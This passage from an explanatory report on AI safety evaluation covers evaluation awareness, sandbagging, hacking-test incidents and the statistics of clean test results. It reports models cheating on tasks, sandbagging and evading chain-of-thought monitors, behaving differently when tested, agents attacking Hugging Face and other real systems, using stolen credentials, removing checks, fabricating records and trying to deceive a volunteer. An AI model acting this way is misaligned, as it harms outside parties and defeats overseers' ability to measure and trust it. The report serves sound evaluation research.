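The first answer would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The last is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR considers none of these answers a robust measurement.

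Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts can also overstate the model's ability, because a model may cheat most on tasks it can't otherwise solve. In Sol's case, discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

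The high estimates also lie far beyond the longest tasks in the test, so they depend on extending the curve. Suppose b equals 1. A model that succeeds at 80 percent of ten-hour tasks then has a horizon of 40 hours, which rises to 90 hours at 90 percent success and 190 hours at 95 percent. If the test contains only a few ten-hour tasks, reclassifying one or two attempts can double the estimate.

METR therefore relied instead on further benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these, it believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, so it judged that Sol would not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. This inference was reasonable, but weaker than one based on a measurement, because a model can depart from the trend.

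### Recognising the test

A model can reason about the test without breaking any rule. OpenAI uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for cases in which a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, discusses how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes this from "oversight gaming", in which the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result is meant to show.

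Evaluation awareness is a narrower term that covers only a model's recognition that it is being tested. Testers usually measure it by searching the model's chain of thought for remarks about being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, reported that this measure rose from 2 to 20.6 percent over an experimental training run. Hua reported on the Alignment Forum that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became more aware of tests during the later stages of its training. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed significantly more awareness of being tested than its earlier models.

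A model can also recognise a test without writing it down. To look for that, Anthropic uses interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity while it works. An investigator reviews each transcript with these tools, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the investigator could connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives these shares of transcripts at that level:

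| Model | Transcripts scored 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Evaluation awareness has also increased in other companies' models. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports, citing OpenAI's system card, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon showed much more of it, with mixed evidence about the effect on its behaviour, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

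cheema's complaint about the Mythos 5.2 card is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. Without that, a reader who learns that awareness shaped a choice in 43 percent of transcripts can't tell whether to trust the safety results less, or by how much. A model that recognises every test and behaves the same anyway would cause no problem.

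One way to measure the effect is to suppress the internal activity associated with being tested and run the test again. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, it found modest increases in some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and with misuse, and limited effects elsewhere, according to the passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The ordinary test had therefore probably made the model look somewhat safer than it was. But the increases could also be a side effect of the suppression. A model may detect malicious requests partly from signs that the situation is staged, and suppressing that detection could make it worse at recognising misuse in real life too. The suppression was also incomplete, because it reduced what the model wrote about being tested more reliably than what it recognised without writing it down. For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic again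 found "only modest behavioral effects" from evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading.

Testers can also compare a test with real use. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen did this for six models in a study published on 3 November 2026. They matched a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the results. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones. Yet every model did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

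The models' guesses about what the test was measuring may explain this result. Models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they guessed correctly that they should respect the warnings, and 22.8 percent of the time when they guessed that the warnings were malicious instructions they should resist. The researchers did not control what the models guessed, so the two groups of attempts may have differed in other ways, and the test cases only approximately matched real ones. Still, the study is good evidence that models don't always behave better when they think someone is watching.

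More realistic tests should be harder for models to detect, but newer models detect smaller flaws. OpenAI finds that an environment which seemed realistic to one generation can look artificial to the next, and that models can detect even simulations built from real conversations when the simulated tools give inconsistent answers. It also monitors models during training and ordinary use, and gives auditing agents a great deal of computing power to search for failures. Those agents have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records. Measuring the failure rate in ordinary use avoids the need for a staged test, but testers can do this only after people have started using the model.

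### Performing below ability

Sandbagging makes a dangerous model look less capable than it is, which undermines claims that the model cannot do something. A model might sandbag to serve a goal of its own, but it could also learn to do so from flawed training. For example, a developer trying to remove a dangerous ability might only teach the model not to show it.

Researchers know more about whether models can sandbag than about how often they do so unprompted. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform and avoid detection, and the monitors reading the model's chain of thought did not catch it. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. It stresses that these were mostly adversarial tests, in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. The results show that finding no sign of sandbagging in a model's chain of thought is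 weak evidence that the model isn't sandbagging, but they don't measure how often models sandbag in ordinary hazard tests.

AISI ran a contest with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI to find out how well testers can detect sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest. A red team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability unless their input contained a secret trigger. The other three were harmless. The red team also gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators. A blue team then had to identify the sandbagging models. It had 160 person-hours without being able to train the models, followed by 80 hours in which it could.

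| Model | What it was | Blue team's confidence in sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase the blue team classified one model correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and concluded that only Cedar, which was sandbagging, was fit to deploy. In the second phase it classified two correctly. The contest's rules rewarded confident answers, so the team's percentages probably exaggerate how sure it was.

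Reading transcripts did not expose Cedar because it had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. Changing the instructions did not help either, because harmless models improved as much as Cedar did. The team also used probes, simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. These correctly flagged Cedar on many tasks, but they also reacted to the double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them. Yew was a small, harmless model that the team already had for comparison, copied and padded to look larger. The investigators expected more from it and mistook its ordinary failures for sandbagging.

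Training on a single correct example worked much better. It restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, although the blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking tasks, and the researchers confirmed that result only later. But it also raised the score of Baobab, a harmless model, by 10 percentage points on a set of science questions, so improvement after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Most models also became nearly unbeatable at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the winning moves.

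Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train the model on examples of the tested task whether or not they suspect sandbagging. Testers don't need to know whether a model was sandbagging if they can measure its performance after this training. In the contest, training a model not to refuse did not undo sandbagging, so the low-refusal versions that testers often use for hazard tests may still be underperforming.

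The contest had only one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice round, which is too few to estimate error rates for general use. In the practice round, which used simpler models, the team caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. The researchers had also trained the models to underperform, as in Greenblatt and colleagues' password experiment, so real sandbagging may be harder to remove.

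### Acting outside the test

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models in hacking tests had acted against real parties outside the tests. A model that succeeds this way gets an inflated score, because it hasn't solved the intended problem.

The July attack on Hugging Face, now the subject of California's lawsuit, was by far the largest. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. METR found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), compared with the two and a half days alleged in the state's complaint. The attack grew out of reward exploitation, as about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files to work out how to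 get past a common hacking evaluation.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. The agents later reached other outsiders, including a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

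Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found six in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The models were doing exercises supplied by Irregular. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

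Each incident involved a different model:

- Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs, extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. It eventually recognised in all four that the system was real, and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Its reasoning had correctly noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.
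- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Researchers usually worry that evaluation awareness will lead a model to behave well because it thinks it is in a test, but Mythos 5 did harm because it wrongly thought it was in one. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a failure of the harness and its operation than to misaligned models. That fairly explains the open connection, but it is a weaker excuse for Opus 4.7, which had recognised the company's systems as real. The newest model behaved best, but three unplanned incidents aren't enough to establish that newer models are safer.

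AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download the tools a real attacker would use. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and to deceive a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

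These figures should not be read as a 21 percent rate for Mythos 5, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent and the runs were not independent. Later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left online. A mistake in some of the instructions also led agents to think the task had no legitimate solution, but others acted this way even when they had what they needed. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also notes that the agents did not break out of AISI's isolated machines.

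| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but models got past the controls | Supposed to be blocked; left open by mistake | Deliberately allowed |
| Scale | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | 6 of 141,006 runs | 10 of 122 runs |
| Discovery | From Hugging Face, according to California's complaint | Review of old transcripts, up to three months later | Security monitoring, three days after the first action |

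OpenAI has since built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. But in AISI's simulated test of supply-chain attacks, Astra went out of scope far more often than Sol. OpenAI cautions in Astra's system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

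### Containment before the test

Reviewing transcripts afterwards is a poor substitute for containment. With six such runs in 141,006, a reviewer who read 1,000 of Anthropic's transcripts at random would have had only about a 4 percent chance of seeing one, and by then the damage would have been done. Testers have to limit what a model can reach before they start. They run the test to find out what the model can do, so they have to assume it may be more capable than they expect.

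Testers should check every route to the internet themselves instead of relying on a contractor's description, and open only the connections that the task needs. They should tell the model which systems it may attack, and confirm that the task has a legitimate solution. They also have to monitor the test as it runs and be able to stop it. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra now alerts people who can halt a run. OpenAI's June warning suggests that testers also need to decide in advance which alerts end a run, because staff under pressure to finish may explain an alert away.

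These measures make the test less like real use. An attacker can search the web, download new tools and ask others for help, so a model without those options may score lower than it would when helping an attacker. Missing websites and simulated services may also help the model recognise that it is being tested. These effects are hard to measure, because that would mean running the same test with the internet open.

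Testers can recover some of the realism by copying useful tools and websites onto isolated machines, or by allowing connections to a short list of real ones. AISI is building such controls into its simulated networks and now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how much risk the extra realism is worth. If a model might attack real systems, it is better to seal the test and accept a somewhat low score, because testers can allow for the low score with a safety margin but can't undo an attack.

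### Whether low scores still mean anything

A sceptic can argue that these effects make low scores on hazard tests worthless, because a dangerous model that holds back scores low, just as a harmless one does.

Suppose testers initially put the chance that a model is dangerous at 20 percent. A harmless model would score low 95 percent of the time, and a dangerous one doing its best would score low 10 percent of the time. After a low score, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 3 percent. But if half of all dangerous models would hold back and always score low, the chance falls only to about 13 percent. If all of them would, the chance is about 21 percent, and the testers have learned nothing useful. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real share of dangerous models that would hold back.

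The argument is strongest for tests of conduct. A well-behaved model and one that behaves well only when it notices a test can both score zero, and more careful testing of the same kind won't distinguish them. The argument is weaker for tests of ability. To hide an ability, a model has to recognise the test, underperform convincingly and keep underperforming after testers have trained it on correct examples. Neither sandbagging model in AISI's contest did the last of these.

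METR is somewhat reassured because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and because OpenAI itself caught and reported other incidents. METR reasons that if OpenAI's monitoring caught those, it would probably catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR also credits OpenAI for not training the model against its chain of thought, since punishing a model for what it writes there may teach it to hide its intentions.

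By the same reasoning, METR could worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because it might have learned to avoid detection. To distinguish such a model from one that actually behaves better, outside testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which they do not get in a traditional pre-release evaluation.

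## What a clean result proves, in numbers

A well-run hazard test can find no failures and still not rule out a dangerous failure rate, even if the model isn't holding back and the graders make no mistakes. What testers can conclude depends heavily on how many trials they ran, and most hazard tests include too few to rule out rare failures.

### The bound after zero failures

A failure here is any result the testers hope not to see, such as a working attack or a harmful answer. If each of n independent trials has probability p of producing a failure, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n.

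The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials, all without failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
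| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

At a failure rate of 0.3 percent, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers need about three million clean trials. AISI's hacking runs cost $10 each on average, so three million would cost $30 million at that rate, and a laboratory trial with three million novices would be impossible.

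The bound means that a model with a higher failure rate would pass the test less than 5 percent of the time. It is not an estimate of the failure rate, which may be zero. It also doesn't mean the true rate has a 95 percent chance of being lower, because that chance depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

Testers can choose a different confidence level, so readers should check which one they used. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control software in a simulated environment, uses 90 percent. At that level, 45 clean runs are enough to conclude that the failure rate is below 5 percent, whereas 95 percent confidence requires 59.

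A result of "none" means little without the number of trials. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in one test. If that test had 50 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 500 cases, the upper limit would be 0.6 percent.

### When the count is not zero

Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate is about 7 to 65 percent. At the lower end, the chance of three or more successes in 10 attempts would be 2.5 percent, and at the upper end, the chance of three or fewer would also be 2.5 percent.

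A later checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, with an interval of 26 to 88 percent. The two checkpoints' intervals overlap a lot. If both had the same true success rate, a standard test for small counts gives about a 37 percent chance of a gap at least this large. The later checkpoint may well be better, but these 20 runs are weak evidence of it.

Perfect scores have the same problem. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the harder "Zero Energy" range in all 12 runs, so the 95 percent lower confidence bound on its success rate is 78 percent.

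Testers who see a failure need more trials to support the same claim. To put a failure rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, they need 299 trials with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two. They also have to choose the number of trials in advance. Suppose they plan 299 trials, see one failure, extend the test to 473 and see no more. Either test would be valid if planned alone, but under this combined rule a model with a true failure rate of 1 percent would pass about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5. If the developer retrains the model to remove the failure, the old trials no longer count because they tested a different model.

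### How far a clean result should change a belief

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two possible failure rates. Suppose testers think it equally likely that a model gives harmful answers to 1 percent or 0.5 percent of prompts. They try AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, and get no harmful answers. The chance that the true rate is 1 percent falls from 50 percent to about 7 percent, so the test was well worth running.

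Now suppose the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. The same clean result lowers the chance of the higher rate only from 50 to 44 percent, because a model with either rate would usually pass.

Suppose a model gives harmful help at one of two possible rates, one twice the other. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result on 100,000 prompts reduces the odds of the higher rate against the lower by less than half. Kaur doesn't claim that help with weapons of mass destruction is that rare, since nobody has good measurements. But if it is, developers need another kind of evidence rather than larger question sets.

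By the same method, a single failure can be mildly reassuring about how often a model fails, even though it disproves any claim that the model cannot fail. At a rate of 1 percent, testers would expect about five harmful answers in 520. Seeing only one favours a rate of half a percent over 1 percent by a factor of nearly seven.

### Related test items count for less than their number

The bound assumes independent trials, but test writers often produce questions in groups, such as several questions about one passage or one request phrased twenty ways. A model that handles one item in a group correctly will probably handle the others too, so each extra item adds less information than an unrelated question would.

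Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much this matters on three ordinary tests. The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error, and a 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. If a fraction s of n independent answers is correct, the standard error is

√(s(1 − s)/n).

A "clustered" standard error adds a term for the correlation between scores in the same group. The last column below gives the number of independent questions that would provide the same precision.

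| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered error divided by ordinary error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, reading comprehension | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | About 1,000 |
| MGSM, school mathematics in several languages | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | About 700 |
| RACE-H, reading comprehension | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | About 2,900 |

Clustering cuts the effective sample size of DROP by almost nine tenths and that of RACE-H by less than a fifth, so testers can't apply the same correction to every benchmark. They have to calculate the clustered standard error from the scores.

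That calculation is impossible for a clean result, because when every trial has the same score, both kinds of standard error are zero and the data don't show how closely the items are related. The cautious choice is to count groups instead of items. If 1,000 prompts consist of 50 scenarios, each worded in 20 ways, the upper bound could be anywhere from 0.3 percent, if each rewording is as informative as a new scenario, to 5.8 percent, if the rewordings add no information.

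*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) follows this practice in checking an evaluation method for false alarms. The check found none in 20 components, so the paper reports an upper limit of 13.9 percent on the false-alarm rate, below the 20 percent tolerance set beforehand. A second count found none in 54, for a limit of 5.4 percent, but it counted components separately under different conditions, so the paper treats that limit as descriptive and bases its claim on the 13.9 percent figure.

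Asking the same question again also helps less than asking a new one. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking it six times cuts it by five ninths. More repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

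Comparing a new model with an older one also takes a large sample. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points requires about 1,000 independent questions. Comparing the models question by question on the same set reduces the number needed, because some questions are hard for both.

### A laboratory trial with "no significant difference"

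Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect an effect that exists. A test with low power will usually find "no significant difference" whether or not there is one. In an uplift trial, that can make a dangerous model look harmless.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the largest trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models were those available in summer 2025, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests.

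The participants worked for eight weeks on harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core series of tasks was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff gave the participants goals but no instructions, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

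The counts are enough to calculate an interval for the difference. One common method, due to Newcombe, starts with an interval for each group. These run from 2.0 to 12.6 percent with AI and from 2.8 to 14.5 percent without it. The largest plausible benefit from AI combines the distance from the AI group's result up to its upper limit, 7.4 points, with the distance from the other group's result down to its lower limit, 3.7 points:

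−1.4 + √(7.4² + 3.7²) = 6.9 percentage points.

The same calculation in the other direction gives −9.9 points, and Hong and colleagues report the same interval. The results are therefore consistent with AI lowering the completion rate by almost 10 points or raising it by 6.9, which would double it from 6.6 to 13.5 percent. The interval for the ratio between the groups is wider still, from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial could not rule out that AI makes a novice more than twice as likely to complete the sequence.

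The trial had so little power because the work was much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish. Given the completion rate they saw, they calculate that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent.

Other results from the same trial suggest that AI did help somewhat:

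- With AI, 68.8 percent of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent without it. This fell just short of significance. It became significant after Hong and colleagues excluded people who had missed too many sessions, but that exclusion weakens the protection that random assignment gives.
- The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers divided the work.
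- A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It put the chance of any benefit at about 85 percent.

The pooled estimate uses far more data than the nine people who finished, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few had succeeded. Its interval also includes 1, which would mean no effect. The interval for the core sequence has the same upper limit by coincidence, since the pooled estimate concerns a single task and the core sequence concerns three tasks completed by the same person.

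Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex laboratory procedures. That fairly describes what they observed, but if doubling the completion rate counts as substantial, the main result alone isn't enough to show that the models don't substantially increase it. They also warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate. Participants got only four hours of training in using AI, 40 percent of the AI group never gave a model an image to analyse, and newer models may help more.

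### Showing that an effect is small

No statistical test can confirm that a difference is exactly zero. As *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, researchers can instead use equivalence testing, in which they choose the smallest difference that would matter, Δ, and test whether the true difference is smaller. The usual version, set out in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, uses one test to reject a difference above +Δ and another to reject a difference below −Δ.

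A hazard tester needs only the upper half, because a model that makes novices worse at building weapons is no cause for concern. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a study of brain stimulation, similarly uses a one-sided test because only one direction of effect was of interest. Its limit is based on what an earlier study could have detected, which makes sense for checking that study's finding. In a hazard test, the limit should instead come from how much extra harm is tolerable, because a limit based on what a trial can detect could be too lenient when the trial is small.

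An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by requiring the developer to show that the difference is small. A small sample makes this harder, so the developer gains nothing by running a weak trial. In an ordinary test, a weak trial can help the developer, because a small sample makes it easier to report no significant difference.

The sample it needs can be very large. Suppose the model has no effect and a proportion p of each group completes the task. To have a 90 percent chance of showing that the increase is below Δ, with a 5 percent risk of wrongly accepting a model that raises completion by Δ, each group needs roughly

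17.1 × p(1 − p)/Δ² people.

With the 6.6 percent completion rate from the laboratory trial, that gives:

| Increase to rule out | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 105 | 210 |
| 5 percentage points | 420 | 840 |
| 2 percentage points | 2,600 | 5,300 |
| 1 percentage point | 10,500 | 21,000 |

Hong and colleagues' trial rules out an increase of 10 points, because the interval's upper end is 6.9. It needed fewer people than the table shows are needed, partly because the AI group happened to do slightly worse. But even an increase of 5 points would nearly double completion, from 6.6 to 11.6 percent. A trial of 840 novices over eight weeks would still not rule out increases that a biosecurity expert might find alarming.

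Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by measuring something more common than complete success, such as how many steps each person finishes. This works only if progress through the early steps predicts success at the end. They could also give participants more time or an easier version of the task, but then the result would apply to a different task.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

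Behaviour that nobody saw during development can become common once a model is in use. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect this simply because people use the models so much. Testers can't run billions of trials, so several groups have tried to get more information from each trial.

The zero-failure bound depends only on whether a model failed, but a model that refuses a dangerous request may have been very close to answering it or nowhere near. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this closeness for each test query as the probability that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. It then uses the highest probabilities to estimate how high the worst one would be in a much larger set of queries.

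In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries produces harmful instructions once in 10,000 answers, and the worst of 1,000 queries does so once in 1,000. The method converts each probability p into −ln p, giving 9.2 and 6.9. The second number is three quarters of the first. If it keeps falling by a quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold, it reaches 5.2 for 10,000 queries and 3.9 for 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.6 and 2 percent. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably have found no harmful instructions, even though the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to produce them about once in 50 answers.

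The method takes the ten most dangerous queries in the test, converts their probabilities to the score −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line relating that score to the logarithm of the number of queries. It assumes that the line continues beyond the data and that future queries come from the same source as the test queries.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for as many as 90,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86 percent of misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72 percent were that close, and the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If the 72 percent and the average error describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The dangerous error is a forecast that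 is too low, which happened 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method.

Even the good forecasts have limits. Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword because that takes little computation, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. The larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the small ones, so the experiments didn't test a forecast for billions of uses. A forecast from ten queries can also change a lot if one of them happens to be unusually dangerous.

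Small risks also add up across users, as they do across one attacker's repeated attempts. If 500,000 people each send a different request with a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing harmful instructions, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99 percent.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes such forecasts from direct estimates of how likely a particular rare event is. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) made direct estimates for 313 harmful requests to five small open models. The researchers first took each model's most predictable answer, then 10,000 answers chosen partly at random, as in normal use.

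| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could come from grading errors. Another AI model judged the answers, and a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63 percent of requests. The large differences between the tested models suggest that judge errors don't explain the whole increase. The tested models are also much smaller than frontier models, so their rates are weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra or Claude.

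To avoid taking 10,000 answers each time, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then sample from this unsafe version. They weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model is to give it relative to the unsafe version, so an answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give counts as one thousandth of a failure. Harmless answers count as zero. The average over all the samples estimates the original model's failure rate.

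This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so an outside tester with only the public version can't use it.

Importance sampling fails if the unsafe version rarely produces the kind of harmful answer that the original would give. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. Suppose the original model sometimes reveals dangerous information in a story, but the unsafe version almost always states it directly. The testers may never see such a story, in which case their estimate will be too low, and they may have no sign that they missed the main route to failure. If they do see one, its very large weight can make the estimate unstable.

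Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request in harmless-looking ways could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often users will get harmful answers.

### What more trials cannot repair

All these methods depend on testing under conditions that resemble real use. Suppose a share s of real uses are of a kind that the test never included, and u is the upper bound for the kinds it did include. The trials contain no information about the missing kinds, where the failure rate could in principle be 100 percent. The bound for all uses together is then

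(1 − s)u + s.

After 1,000 clean trials, u is 0.3 percent. If 1 percent of uses are of a kind the test left out, the overall bound rises to 1.3 percent. A million clean trials would only bring it down to 1.0 percent. To lower it further, testers have to identify the omitted uses and test them, or have some other reason to think those uses are safe.

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, every trial is unrepresentative for the same reason. Kaur notes that clean results then prove even less, because the trials are no longer independent and a million of them may carry no more information than a few.

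Attackers cause a different problem, because they don't choose their prompts at random. Suppose ten out of a million possible prompts get past a model's safeguards. A test of 100,000 prompts, chosen at random, would miss all ten about 35 percent of the time. Even if it found one, the measured failure rate would be only 1 in 100,000. But an attacker who finds a working prompt can reuse it and share it, and the safeguards will fail close to 100 percent of the time for anyone who uses it.

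Developers can respond by searching for failures themselves. Jones and colleagues point out that a search may find failures too unusual to matter in practice, and may miss others if developers look in the wrong place. A search that finds nothing also gives no simple upper bound on the failure rate, because its attempts are neither independent nor typical of ordinary use.

The strength of the evidence from a failed search depends on how well the searchers can distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. In Kaur's illustrative example, a red team would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to shift the odds as much between a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 2,000. If the red team would succeed against 90 percent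 of both safe and unsafe models, its failure would not change the odds. A developer can estimate these success rates by planting weaknesses in some models, as AISI's contest did with sandbagging, though weaknesses that arise in training may be harder to find.

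## Recording a test so that others can repeat it

The upper bound on a failure rate depends on how many trials the testers ran, which ones they excluded and how they scored the rest. Outsiders can check the bound only if the testers recorded all of this and shared the record. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) found that the reports developers publish with new models often omit basic details of method.

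### Four ways to check a test

The record a test needs depends on whether an outsider will recheck the analysis, rerun the test, replicate it with new materials, or only confirm that the testers followed their stated procedure.

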